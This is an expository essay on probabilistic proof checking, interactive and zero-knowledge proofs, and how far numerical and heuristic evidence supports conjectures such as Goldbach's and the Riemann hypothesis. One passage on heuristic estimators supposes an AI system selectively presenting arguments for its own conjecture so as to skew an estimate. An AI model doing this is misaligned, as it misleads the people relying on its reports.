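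The coin tosses in the last step deal with the single bad line. If the proposed solution violates one equation out of 10,000, the sum is wrong whenever that equation is included, which happens half the time. If it violates several, the sum is wrong whenever an odd number of them are included, which also happens half the time.

Altered places in the tables reduce these chances. If either table differs from every genuine encoding in more than 1/18 of its places, the linearity test fails with probability above 1/36. Otherwise, altered places spoil the look-ups in step 2 with probability at most 4/18, which leaves a chance of at least 1/4 − 4/18 = 1/36 of catching a mismatch. Step 3 has a higher chance of catching an error. One pass therefore reads 12 bits and rejects a false statement with probability at least 1/36. Twenty-five passes read 300 bits and bring the soundness error just under 1/2.

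Those 25 passes make up one round. The proof string is fixed before the verifier makes any choices, and each round uses fresh random bits, so a false statement has at most an even chance of passing each round, whatever happened in the others. The probability that it passes 30 rounds is at most (1/2)³⁰, or less than one in a billion. The verifier has then read 9,000 bits, about a kilobyte, and would read no more if the original proof were a million times longer. Even if only one statement in a thousand were true to begin with, the odds that an accepted statement is false would be less than one in a million, by Bayes' theorem.

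Any string that passes the check with noticeable probability is close to the encoding of an actual solution. Protected look-ups can recover that solution bit by bit, so such a string lets us extract the formal proof as well as giving evidence that the statement is true.

The drawback is length, because the tables have 2ⁿ and 2^(n²) entries. A system with only 20 unknowns would need about 2⁴⁰⁰ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The proof of the full theorem avoids this by encoding the solution as the values of a low-degree polynomial, which is much more compact, and using the Hadamard encoding only for tiny pieces of the verifier's work. The project *the PCP Theorem in Lean* aims to formalize the exponential-length version.

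### The 1991 proposal for checking mathematics

The idea of using such encodings on real mathematics is older than the PCP theorem. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) opens with proofs too large for one person to check. Its examples are the computer proof of the four colour theorem and the classification of the finite simple groups, whose proof ran to an estimated 15,000 pages, with different members of a large team proving different lemmas.

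"Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time" proves that a program can turn any formal proof of length N into a "transparent" proof in time N^(1+ε), for any fixed ε above zero. A verifier can then check the transparent proof in time bounded by a fixed power of log N. Even the number of particles in the visible universe has a logarithm under 300. A smaller ε makes the encoding shorter but raises the power of log N in the checking time.

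In their plan, only the tiny checker had to be reliable, so "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". The supercomputers could run untested software on faulty hardware, because the random checks would reveal an error in their output.

The theorem also had to be written in an error-correcting code. Otherwise, a prover could submit a correct proof of a slightly different theorem, and a checker that reads only a few places would miss the change. Even a theorem that looks short can be long when stated formally, because the statement has to include its definitions and axioms. Babai and colleagues expected a self-contained theorem in topology, for instance, to include a good deal of textbook material. The PCP theorem avoids this encoding requirement by letting the verifier read the whole statement, so the verifier's running time grows with the statement's length,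 although the number of queries does not.

### Why mathematicians check formal proofs directly

Thirty-five years later, nobody checks mathematics this way. The proof has to be formal first, and most proofs are not. Even in OpenAI's October release, most papers came without any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The de Bruijn factor, the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version, is probably very large for theoretical computer science, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

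AI systems are quickly removing this obstacle. Anthropic started a team of Claude provers on Fermat's Last Theorem on 7 August 2026, and they had a Lean proof by 17 August. The version Anthropic checked that month has about 13 million lines. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes another project, in which language-model agents wrote all the Lean code for a central theorem about interactive proofs with entangled quantum provers.

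But once a formal proof exists, a computer can usually read all of it. Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checker con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. An independent checker, nanoda, took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads. Dozens of people had compiled the library within about a day of its release.

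Encoding such a proof would take longer than checking it, because whoever encodes it has to run the complete check, record the steps, and then turn the record into something even longer. The encoding would save each later reader a few minutes. It could be worthwhile if the proof had many readers, if they had weak computers (con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory for this proof), or if the author wanted to keep the proof secret.

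The random checks also wouldn't remove the risk of misformalization, since their guarantee covers only the formal statement. In the project on quantum provers, the researchers and one of the original paper's authors therefore had to audit the theorem and every definition it depends on by eye.

### Interactive proofs

The encodings grew out of research on interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, the verifier, an ordinary randomized program, questions a prover that can have unlimited computing power. The prover cannot predict the questions, and if it is defending a false claim, it will contradict itself with high probability.

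Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the best-known example, the sum-check protocol. Suppose the prover claims that the values of a polynomial P(x₁, …, xₙ), taken over every combination of 0s and 1s for its variables, add up to S. With 50 variables the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, and the verifier never computes the sum.

The prover first sends a polynomial s(X) in one variable, which is supposed to be the sum of P over all the other variables when x₁ = X. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = S, picks a random remainder r, and asks the prover to justify the value s(r) in the same way. Each step fixes one more variable. At the end, only a single claimed value of P is left, which the verifier can check by computing it.

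The four values of P = x₁x₂ + x₁ at inputs of 0 and 1 add up to 3, and an honest prover sends s(X) = 3X. A prover who claims that the sum is 4 must send a different polynomial, such as 4X. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, so unless r is that point, the prover must then defend a false claim about s(r). In general, a step turns a false claim into a true one with probability at most d/p, where d is the degree in that step's variable. For 50 variables, degree 2 and a prime p near 2⁶¹, the total soundness error is below 10⁻¹⁶.

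Adi Shamir and the inventors of the protocol showed that such conversations can settle every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that researchers believe is much larger than NP. Their prover might need enormous computing power. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) presents interactive proofs for everyday computations in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time. A server can then do a long calculation for a client and convince the client that the result is right.

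The conversation convinces only the person who asked the questions, because anyone who reads the transcript later has to trust that the prover did not know the questions in advance.

### Succinct arguments

Cryptography can replace the conversation between prover and verifier with a short file. Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* shows how to give every computation a short certificate of its correctness, building on an interactive protocol by Joe Kilian.

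The prover writes out a probabilistically checkable proof and condenses it with a hash function, a public function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint commits the prover to the whole proof, because finding another string with the same fingerprint is infeasible. The prover then applies the hash function again to turn the fingerprint into a list of positions, which serve as the verifier's random queries. The prover publishes the bits at those positions, with enough intermediate fingerprints to show that they belong to the committed proof, and nobody needs to store or send the rest.

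This file is sound only if the prover's computing power is limited. With enough time, a cheat could find two strings with the same fingerprint, or keep altering a false proof until the hash function selected positions that didn't reveal the error. Thirty rounds would be too few, because a soundness error of 2⁻³⁰ lets a cheat produce a false certificate in about a billion attempts. Designers aim for an error nearer 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Cryptographers call such a certificate an argument, to distinguish it from a proof that is sound against any prover. For the most common type, the formal definition in *Prezta* (2026) requires only that a polynomial-time adversary have a negligible chance of success.

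Treating the hash function's output as random is a further assumption. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this assumption can fail for a standard design based on sum-check. For any particular hash function, they could write a program and get the system to accept a false claim about it.

A succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, or SNARK, is a certificate of this kind that also shows that the prover has the supporting data. Modern versions usually encode a computation as polynomials and commit the prover to those polynomials. *MTU* (2025), which presents hardware to speed up the work, describes the proofs as typically small and fast to verify, but says they take a lot of computation to produce. *Running Core's real consensus code inside a zkVM*, a benchmark posted in August 2026, measured proving times for ordinary software. It split the verification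 of one Bitcoin block into 16 chunks and proved them on a single graphics processor. Some chunks took under five minutes, but one took more than two hours.

### Showing that a Lean proof exists without revealing it

A zero-knowledge argument convinces the verifier that the prover has a proof and reveals nothing else about it. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built a system called zkPi that does this for Lean theorems, though it handled only part of Lean's language. A company that has proved its secret program safe could use such a system to convince others of this without publishing a proof that would reveal the source code.

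In *microLean and macroLean* (2026), Wang, Li and two other MIT students extended the idea to the whole Lean language. They ran the nanoda checker inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs a program and produces an argument that it did so correctly. The verifier receives fingerprints of the checker and of the hidden input, a commitment to the theorem, and a file of about four kilobytes. The students measured the computing resources this required for three very simple theorems.

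| Theorem | Direct check in Lean | Producing the argument | Verifying the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not not not A" implies "not A" | 1.2 ms | 909 s | 292 ms |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 ms | 1,144 s | 274 ms |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 ms | 957 s | 276 ms |

Producing an argument for a theorem that Lean checks in a few thousandths of a second takes at least 15 minutes, and verifying that argument takes over a hundred times as long as the direct check. For such small theorems, secrecy is the only real benefit. But verification time and file size hardly change from one theorem to the next, so for a proof that takes Lean hours, verification would be far quicker than a direct check.

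The difficulty is how long the prover takes. Much of the 15 minutes goes on a final compression step that takes a fixed amount of time. Without that step, and without secrecy, the argument for n + m = m + n took 120 seconds, about 46,000 times as long as the direct check. Nanoda used roughly 37 thread-hours on the Riemann hypothesis proof. If the same ratio applied, an argument for that proof would take nearly two centuries on one such machine. This is a crude extrapolation from tiny examples, and the ratio may well fall for larger proofs. The work can also run on many graphics processors at once.

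Any bug in the checker would undermine the whole scheme, and secrecy makes bugs harder to notice. In March 2026 Google announced a quantum algorithm for breaking a common form of encryption and published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the algorithm. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that a team led by Keegan Ryan found that the same system could prove false claims, including that the encryption could be broken without any Toffoli gates, the logical operations such an algorithm depends on. The cryptography had worked as designed, but the program whose output it certified had a flaw, which Google and its collaborators corrected in mid-April.

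Formal proofs can reduce this risk too. The Lean library *ArkLib* contains machine-checked soundness proofs for sum-check and related protocols, and *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) verifies working code against it. Coverage is still partial. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a formal verification of SP1, the virtual machine that the MIT students used, and found that the verification assumed, without proof, that the machine's memory was consistent and that some look-up tables were correct.

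### Models trained to prove their answers

A trained model usually comes with an average accuracy, which doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum addressed this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (NeurIPS, December 2025) by training a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The model succeeds on most inputs from some distribution, but this is only an observed rate. The bound on the verifier's soundness error, its chance of accepting a wrong answer, holds for every input and every model, including one built to deceive it.

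The idea was tested on greatest common divisors. For 221 and 299, the model should answer 13 and supply the numbers −4 and 3. The verifier checks that 13 divides both inputs and that −4 × 221 + 3 × 299 = 13. Any common divisor of 221 and 299 must divide the left-hand side, and therefore 13, so none can be larger than 13. This verifier makes no random choices and never accepts a wrong answer.

A small transformer trained only to give answers was right nearly every time but proved none of them. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it proved about 60 percent of its answers. Reinforcement learning, with the verifier's acceptance as the reward, raised this to about 78 percent. Training on proofs that included the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm worked best, with about 96 percent of answers proved.

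The approach needs a good verifier for the kind of question being asked, and one is not always available. When reading all the data is impractical, the verifier can use an interactive proof of proximity. It then reads only part of the input, and is guaranteed to catch a false claim only when the input is far from every input for which the claim would be true. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) applies such proofs to evaluating AI models.

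A proof assistant is the obvious verifier for mathematics. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) gives AI agents tasks in which the agent plays the prover, Merlin, and a program plays the verifier, Arthur. In the mathematical task, the whole conversation is one message from Merlin, a Lean file of at most 262,144 bytes, which Arthur reads in full. Arthur compiles the file, checks that it proves the assigned theorem, and rejects it if the proof depends on any axiom, even one of Lean's standard three.

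## How far can numerical and heuristic evidence support a conjecture?

The spot checks described in the last section require a complete proof, and Goldbach's conjecture does not have one. Mathematicians believe the conjecture because of a very large number of confirmed cases and a calculation that treats the primes as random.

### Goldbach's conjecture in a random model

Harald Cramér proposed the standard random model of the primes in the 1930s. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln n numbers near n is prime. Cramér imagined a random set that contains each number n above 2 with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. If a property is almost certain to hold for such a set, mathematicians guess that it also holds for the primes.

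An even number N near 4 × 10¹⁸ has a natural logarithm of about 43 and splits into two smaller numbers in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. In the model, both parts of a typical split are "prime" with probability about 1/43², or 1 in 1,800, so N should be a sum of two primes in about 10¹⁵ ways. If the splits are independent, the probability that none of them gives two primes is about e^(−10¹⁵), a decimal point followed by more than 400 trillion zeros. The probability that N or any larger even number has no such split is only about 2,000 times as large, because each even number is less likely to fail than the one before.

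In the model, small even numbers are far more likely to be exceptions than large ones. The chance is a few percent for a number near 100 and below one in a million for a number near 1,000. So if the conjecture were false by chance alone, the exception would almost certainly be small enough to find by hand.

Computers have checked the even Goldbach conjecture much further. A project led by Tomás Oliveira e Silva reached 4 × 10¹⁸ in April 2012 and found no exception, after the equivalent of about 780 years on a single processor core, according to its website, *Goldbach conjecture verification*. The project double-checked only the first tenth of that range. Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi published the result in 2014 as *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*. *GoldbachGPU* (Llorente-Saguer, March 2026) still gave 4 × 10¹⁸ as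 the state of the art, although the developers of Gridbach, a grid computing project, describe their project as updating the record.

### What the model leaves out

The same calculation gives an odd number N near 4 × 10¹⁸ about 10¹⁵ ways to be a sum of two primes. It has at most one, because one of the primes must be even, and so must be 2. The other must then be N − 2, which is usually composite. The model therefore gives a probability very close to 1 to a claim that is false for most odd numbers.

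Hardy and Littlewood's formula of 1922 corrects the estimate for divisibility by each prime. If N is even, a random x and N − x are both odd with probability 1/2, instead of the 1/4 that independence would give, so the estimate doubles. If 3 does not divide N, both parts avoid multiples of 3 with probability 1/3 instead of 4/9, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. If 3 does divide N, the factor is 3/2. The product of these factors over all primes is at least 1.32 for every even N.

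For N = 1,000,000, the uncorrected model predicts about 3,060 ways and the corrected one about 5,390. The true number is 5,402. *Goldbach conjecture verification* reports that a refined version of the formula is off by at most 40,150 for every even number up to 10¹⁰. Numbers near the top of that range have at least 27 million ways each, counting 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 separately.

Correcting for small primes does not fix every error in Cramér's model. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the model fails on a question where it had seemed reliable, the number of primes between x and x + (ln x)³. In the model, this number is very close to (ln x)² for every large x. Maier showed that the actual number is higher than (ln x)² by at least a fixed percentage for infinitely many x, and lower by at least a fixed percentage for infinitely many others. The cause is again divisibility. Let P be the product of all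 the primes up to some limit. The numbers just after any multiple of P have the same pattern of small divisors. For some interval lengths, this pattern leaves more numbers than usual that could be prime, and for others it leaves fewer.

Andrew Granville later argued from the same effect that the largest gaps between primes probably exceed Cramér's prediction by at least 12 percent. Errors of this size do not threaten Goldbach's conjecture, since an exception would require all 10¹⁵ splits to fail. But experts had used the model for half a century before Maier found the error.

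### Patterns that failed at large numbers

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 on, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The conjecture holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails for the next one. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it fails somewhere, and Minoru Tanaka identified the first failure in 1980. In that region, numbers with an even number of prime factors never outnumber the rest by more than 829.

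These 906 million confirmations are much weaker evidence than they appear because they are not independent. If one side leads by 10,000 at some n, it will still lead for the next 9,999 values. In a fair coin-tossing game of 906 million rounds, the probability that a given player is never ahead is about 1 in 38,000. That is still small, but the tally of factors is also slightly biased towards odd counts, which makes a long lead for that side less surprising.

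The Mertens conjecture of 1897 concerns a similar tally, M(x). It leaves out numbers divisible by a square greater than 1, and counts +1 for each remaining number up to x with an even number of prime factors and −1 for each with an odd number. Franz Mertens conjectured that M(x) always stays below √x in size for x above 1. From the first few hundred values up to 10¹⁶, its size never exceeds 0.58√x. Yet Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that M(x) sometimes exceeds 1.06√x. Their proof did not identify a specific x where this happens, and later work has shown only that the first failure lies below e raised to the power 1.6 × 10⁴⁰.

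A third pattern is that li(x), the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x, slightly overestimates π(x), the number of primes up to x, in every table of primes. At 10¹⁸ the excess is 21,949,555, and computations have found no reversal up to 10¹⁹. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often. The first time is probably near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. The difference is a steady bias plus a sum of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function, and π(x) overtakes li(x) only when enough waves peak together. Their greatest combined height grows roughly like ln ln ln x, which is 1.3 at 10¹⁸ and only 1.9 at 10³¹⁶.

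Suppose someone gives a conjecture an even chance of being true. She thinks that if it is false, its first failure is equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 316. Checking every case up to 10¹⁸ and finding no failure eliminates 18 of those 316 possibilities and raises her probability from 50 to 51.5 percent.

Leonhard Euler's conjecture on fourth powers failed sooner. In 1769 he proposed that three positive fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. By 1967 a computer search had ruled out every sum up to 220,000⁴. Noam Elkies found a solution two decades later, and Roger Frye then found the smallest: 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. A rough count would have given reason to expect solutions. There are about T⁴ ways to choose four numbers up to T, and the two sides of the equation differ by up to about T⁴, so they agree by chance about once in T⁴ attempts. We should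 therefore expect a roughly constant number of new solutions each time T doubles.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture

*Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (Farmer, 2022) reports that computers have confirmed the hypothesis for more than 12.3 trillion zeros. *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis* (Ivić, 2003) calls such computations perhaps the most important concrete reason for believing it, but advises great care in relying on numerical evidence in this field.

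Odlyzko had a more specific reason for caution, which Farmer relates. S(t) measures how far the number of zeros up to height t is from its expected value. Odlyzko thought the zeta function was unlikely to show its true behavior until S(t) was routinely above 100. The largest value in the computations was 3.345. A theorem of Atle Selberg implies that the typical size of S(t) grows so slowly that it would reach 100 only at heights around e^(e^200,000).

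Other evidence for the Riemann hypothesis was stronger. André Weil proved the analogous statement for curves over finite fields in the 1940s, and Pierre Deligne extended it to higher dimensions in 1974. The spacing of the zeta function's zeros also matched the spacing of the eigenvalues of large random matrices, a prediction separate from whether the zeros lie on the critical line. Farmer used random matrices to answer three of the five published arguments for doubting the hypothesis and cited recent results against the other two, but did not claim to have shown that the hypothesis was true.

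If the signs in M(x) were fair coin tosses, the absolute value of M(x) would almost certainly stay below x^(1/2 + ε) for all large enough x, for any ε above zero. This bound is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The absolute value would also almost certainly exceed every fixed multiple of √x at some point, which contradicts the Mertens conjecture. The coin-toss model therefore predicted that the Riemann hypothesis was true and, correctly, that the Mertens conjecture was false.

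Alpöge's proof with Claude in November 2026 confirmed the hypothesis but did not show which of the earlier arguments came closest to the real reason. The number theorist Maksym Radziwill, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, complained that the proof gives no explanation of why the hypothesis is true.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture had much less support. It concerns polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons and cubes. In the 1950s Warren Hirsch asked whether any two corners of a d-dimensional polytope with n flat sides are connected by a path of at most n − d edges. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its shortest path between two corners exceeded the limit by only about 5 percent. Attention then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the weaker claim that some polynomial in n and d bounds the number of edges needed. If it were false, the traditional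 form of the simplex method, which solves optimization problems by moving from corner to corner, could not always finish in polynomial time.

All known examples fitted the polynomial bound in the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, but the best general upper bounds grew faster than any polynomial, and nobody had a convincing reason to think the true bound was smaller. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. In 2010, Gil Kalai ran an online collaboration that tried both to prove and to disprove it. OpenAI's disproof of 24 November 2026 came with a Lean certificate. Huiberts says the smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10^(10¹⁹), so no search through examples would have found it.

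| Claim | Range without an exception | Prediction of a random model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pólya's conjecture | n up to 906,150,256 | false | false |
| Mertens conjecture | x up to 10¹⁶ | false | false |
| π(x) is always below li(x) | x up to 10¹⁹ | false | false |
| Euler's claim on fourth powers | sums up to 220,000⁴ | false | false |
| Riemann hypothesis | 12.3 trillion zeros | true | true |
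| Goldbach's conjecture | N up to 4 × 10¹⁸ | true | open |

The table makes random models look infallible because it includes only well-known cases in which they did well. It omits, for example, the odd numbers that are not sums of two primes, where a simple random model fails.

### Why a list of famous cases is not a fair sample

Other long-standing questions were settled in 2026, some by proof and others by disproof. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the release with the Hirsch disproof also contained a proof of the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, about patterns of overlap that large families of sets cannot avoid. Enikos' *AI και Μαθηματικά* (2026), a Greek news report, says that a counterexample short enough for a social media post disproved most versions of the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. De Toffoli and Duede mention in *AI's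 Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an AI system had already disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős in May. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many complexity theorists had used as a working assumption, was disproved in October.

A related form of Goldbach's conjecture turned out to be true. In this form, the two positive numbers that add up to each even number must each have an odd number of prime factors but need not be prime, so 8 and 12 are allowed. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved it for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. GPT-6 Astra then proved it for every even number above 2 without that assumption, and Lean verified the proof, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report from September.

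Counting the true and false conjectures in such a list would not give the probability that the next one is true, because the list is not a random sample. Textbooks repeat Pólya's conjecture because its failure was surprising. A guess that fails at n = 30 never gets a name, and one that is proved within a week soon becomes an ordinary lemma. Problems that remain open for decades are unusually hard, and those that AI systems solved in 2026 were within reach of their methods.

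The October release from OpenAI is a broader sample, but it has the same problem. Leech and colleagues note that the company tried about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, of which 78, or 21 percent, were counterexamples. That percentage is not the share of conjectures that are false, because some of the other results refute a claim by a general argument, many problems were not yes-or-no conjectures, and the unsolved nine tenths may contain a different proportion of false conjectures. Estimating a useful rate would require listing conjectures in advance and grading the evidence for each before anyone knew the answer.

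### What makes evidence strong

Pólya studied this question in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). A conjecture gains support when one of its consequences is found to be true. The support is stronger if the consequence would have been unlikely were the conjecture false, and if it differs in kind from the consequences already checked. Both rules follow from Bayes' theorem. If a consequence would have probability 1/100 were the conjecture false, finding it true multiplies the odds on the conjecture by 100. If it would have probability 99.9999 percent, the odds rise by only one part in a million. Checking Goldbach's conjecture for one more even number after a billion successes is like the second case, while the agreement between the zeros of the zeta function and random matrices was closer to the first.

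The philosopher Alan Baker went further in a 2007 paper on induction in mathematics, concluding that a run of successes does not by itself justify belief in a general claim about numbers. A biologist can hope that a thousand examined swans are typical, but checked numbers never are, because they are all small compared with nearly all the remaining numbers, and size often matters in arithmetic. In Baker's view, mathematicians' confidence in Goldbach's conjecture comes instead from how the number of ways to write an even number N as a sum of two primes grows with N.

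Pólya's conjecture supports Baker's warning. Goldbach's conjecture is different because its small cases are the most likely to fail, so checking them is a severe test. But we know this only from the random model or from a table of how many ways each even number splits into two primes, since a record of successes alone would look the same for both conjectures.

Evidence is also stronger when it comes with a reason why the claim should hold. For Goldbach's conjecture, the reason is the Hardy–Littlewood formula. The same method gives a formula for the number of ways to write an odd number as a sum of three primes, and Ivan Vinogradov proved that formula for large odd numbers in 1937. In 2013, Harald Helfgott completed the proof that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. These results support the reasoning behind the two-prime formula in a way that checking another billion even numbers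 could not.

Timothy Gowers proposed in a 2023 essay on why mathematicians believe unproved statements that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If some enormous even number were not a sum of two primes, about 10¹⁵ chances to be such a sum would all have failed. By Gowers's principle there would have to be a reason, as there is for odd numbers, and nobody has suggested one in almost three centuries. The principle gives less support to Pólya's conjecture, because it would not be outrageous for a long lead to end eventually.

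### Attempts to write down the rules

A program can check a proof because logicians have stated exactly what counts as one. Heuristic arguments have no such rules. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to supply them in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, starting from a principle that Terence Tao described earlier. The principle is that if one knows nothing about how two events are related, one should estimate the probability that both occur by multiplying their estimated probabilities, and revise the result if a connection turns up.

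Christiano and colleagues conclude that a probability obtained by assuming independence measures only the uncertainty due to chance. It leaves out the risk that someone will notice a connection. Their example is twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. Treating the two members of each pair as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, and the corrections known so far together raise this estimate by about 30 percent. The estimate grows without limit as N increases, so the argument gives probability 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes. But it also gives probability 1 to the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, when the only such pair is 2 and 3.

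That risk is hard to estimate, because a problem with hidden structure can look just like one without it. The rough count for fourth powers also applies to Fermat's equation a³ + b³ = c³. There are about T³ choices up to T, each with a chance of about 1/T³ of being a solution, so we expect a few new solutions with every doubling of T. Euler proved that there are none. For exponents above 3, the expected number of solutions beyond any large T is tiny. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), records that Erdős and Stanisław Ulam used a heuristic argument to support Fermat's Last Theorem in 1971.

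Christiano and colleagues propose a program called a heuristic estimator, which takes a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess that it revises as more arguments come in. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120.

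Before any digit is calculated, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate for the total is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations the estimate is 78, the true total. The sum of twenty random digits has a standard deviation of about 13, so the first estimate, which was off by 12, was reasonable.

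But the estimates may not improve at every step. Someone who wanted a high figure could present only the calculations that produce an 8 or a 9. Each calculation would be correct but would move the estimate further from 78. An estimator could allow for this if it were told how the arguments had been chosen, but a list of arguments does not normally include that information. The same danger arises when an AI system supplies the heuristic arguments for its own conjecture.

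The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates, and an estimator given a proof that a quantity is at least zero should not return a negative estimate. The researchers knew of no estimator with all six. The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it could otherwise correct them in advance. One way to make this precise is to require that the errors average out over many problems and are unrelated to certain simple predictors. For one natural problem, estimating the average product of correlated normal variables, the researchers proved that finding an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Researchers believe no efficient program can do this.

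In 2025 the Alignment Research Center proposed a test case for Gowers's principle. A random reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits should, by chance, send about 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in n zeros to outputs that also end in n zeros. A circuit with no such input would be an outrageous coincidence. The center conjectures that an efficient program could recognize a short explanation for every such circuit, while accepting no explanation for 99 percent of random circuits. The explanation need not be a proof, and only has to indicate a structure that ordinary circuits lack.

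*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, describes an algorithm that runs a simulated betting market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for shares in mathematical statements, and a share is worth 1 if its statement is true. The algorithm chooses prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The prices therefore converge to consistent probabilities. If no efficient strategy can predict a sequence of digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 1/10 long before anyone computes the digit. These guarantees hold only in the long run, so they do not determine a price for Goldbach's conjecture on any given day. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

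### Formulas found by machine search

When a program tries a large number of candidate formulas, some will match the data by accident. The Ramanujan Machine, which Gal Raayoni and colleagues described in 2021, computes many continued fractions and looks for ones whose values match expressions in constants such as e and π. One of its finds was

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …))).

The more formulas a program tries, the more digits must agree before we can rule out coincidence. Suppose it tries to express a constant near 1 in the form (a + bπ + c ln 2)/d, where a, b and c are whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 and d is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. There are 2,001³ × 1,000 such formulas, or about 8 × 10¹², with about 6 × 10¹¹ of their values per unit of length near 1. To match the constant to D decimal places, a value must lie in an interval of width about 10⁻ᴰ, so we should expect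 about 6 × 10^(11 − D) accidental matches.

At ten decimal places there would be about 60 accidental matches, so a match would be worthless as evidence. The expected number falls to roughly one at twelve places and 6 × 10⁻⁹ at twenty. If the program searches for formulas for 1,000 different constants, it needs three more digits for the same assurance, and 24 digits to bring the expected number of accidental matches in the whole search below one in a billion. Even if only one constant in a million really has a formula of this form, true matches at that precision would still be about a million times as likely as accidental ones.

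As a rule of thumb, the number of matching digits must be well above the total number of digits in the formula's coefficients. Here a typical formula has four coefficients of three digits each, which gives twelve. For formulas with other operations, one can count the possible strings of symbols instead. With 16 symbols there are 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴, strings of length 20, so a search through all of them could produce accidental matches to around 24 digits.

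The same arithmetic applies to other machine-made conjectures. If a program generates a million false inequalities, and each has one chance in a thousand of passing a numerical test, about a thousand will pass. A report that lists only the inequalities that passed is uninformative unless it also gives the number tested.

Two quantities can nearly match for a reason other than equality. The number e^(π√163) is within 10⁻¹² of a whole number but is not one, and the theory of elliptic curves explains why it comes so close. A near miss can also count against a claim. Christiano and colleagues remark that a claimed theorem involving a constant like 3.14158 is probably false, because the constant looks as if it should be π.

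Jonathan and Peter Borwein published a more extreme example in 1992. It is the sum of ⌊n tanh π⌋/10ⁿ over every whole number n from 1, where tanh π is about 0.99627 and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The sum agrees with 1/81 to 268 decimal places, more than any count of candidate formulas would require, but the two are not equal. For n up to 268, rounding down always gives n − 1, and if that continued forever the sum would be exactly 1/81. At n = 269, it gives 267 instead of 268.

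## Do mathematicians have good reason to refuse probabilistic proofs?

Banks rely on numbers that pass a few dozen rounds of the Miller–Rabin test, but mathematicians who keep lists of the largest known primes accept only numbers deductively proved prime. The computer scientist David Harel remarked that very probable answers are good enough for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival", but apparently not for mathematics.

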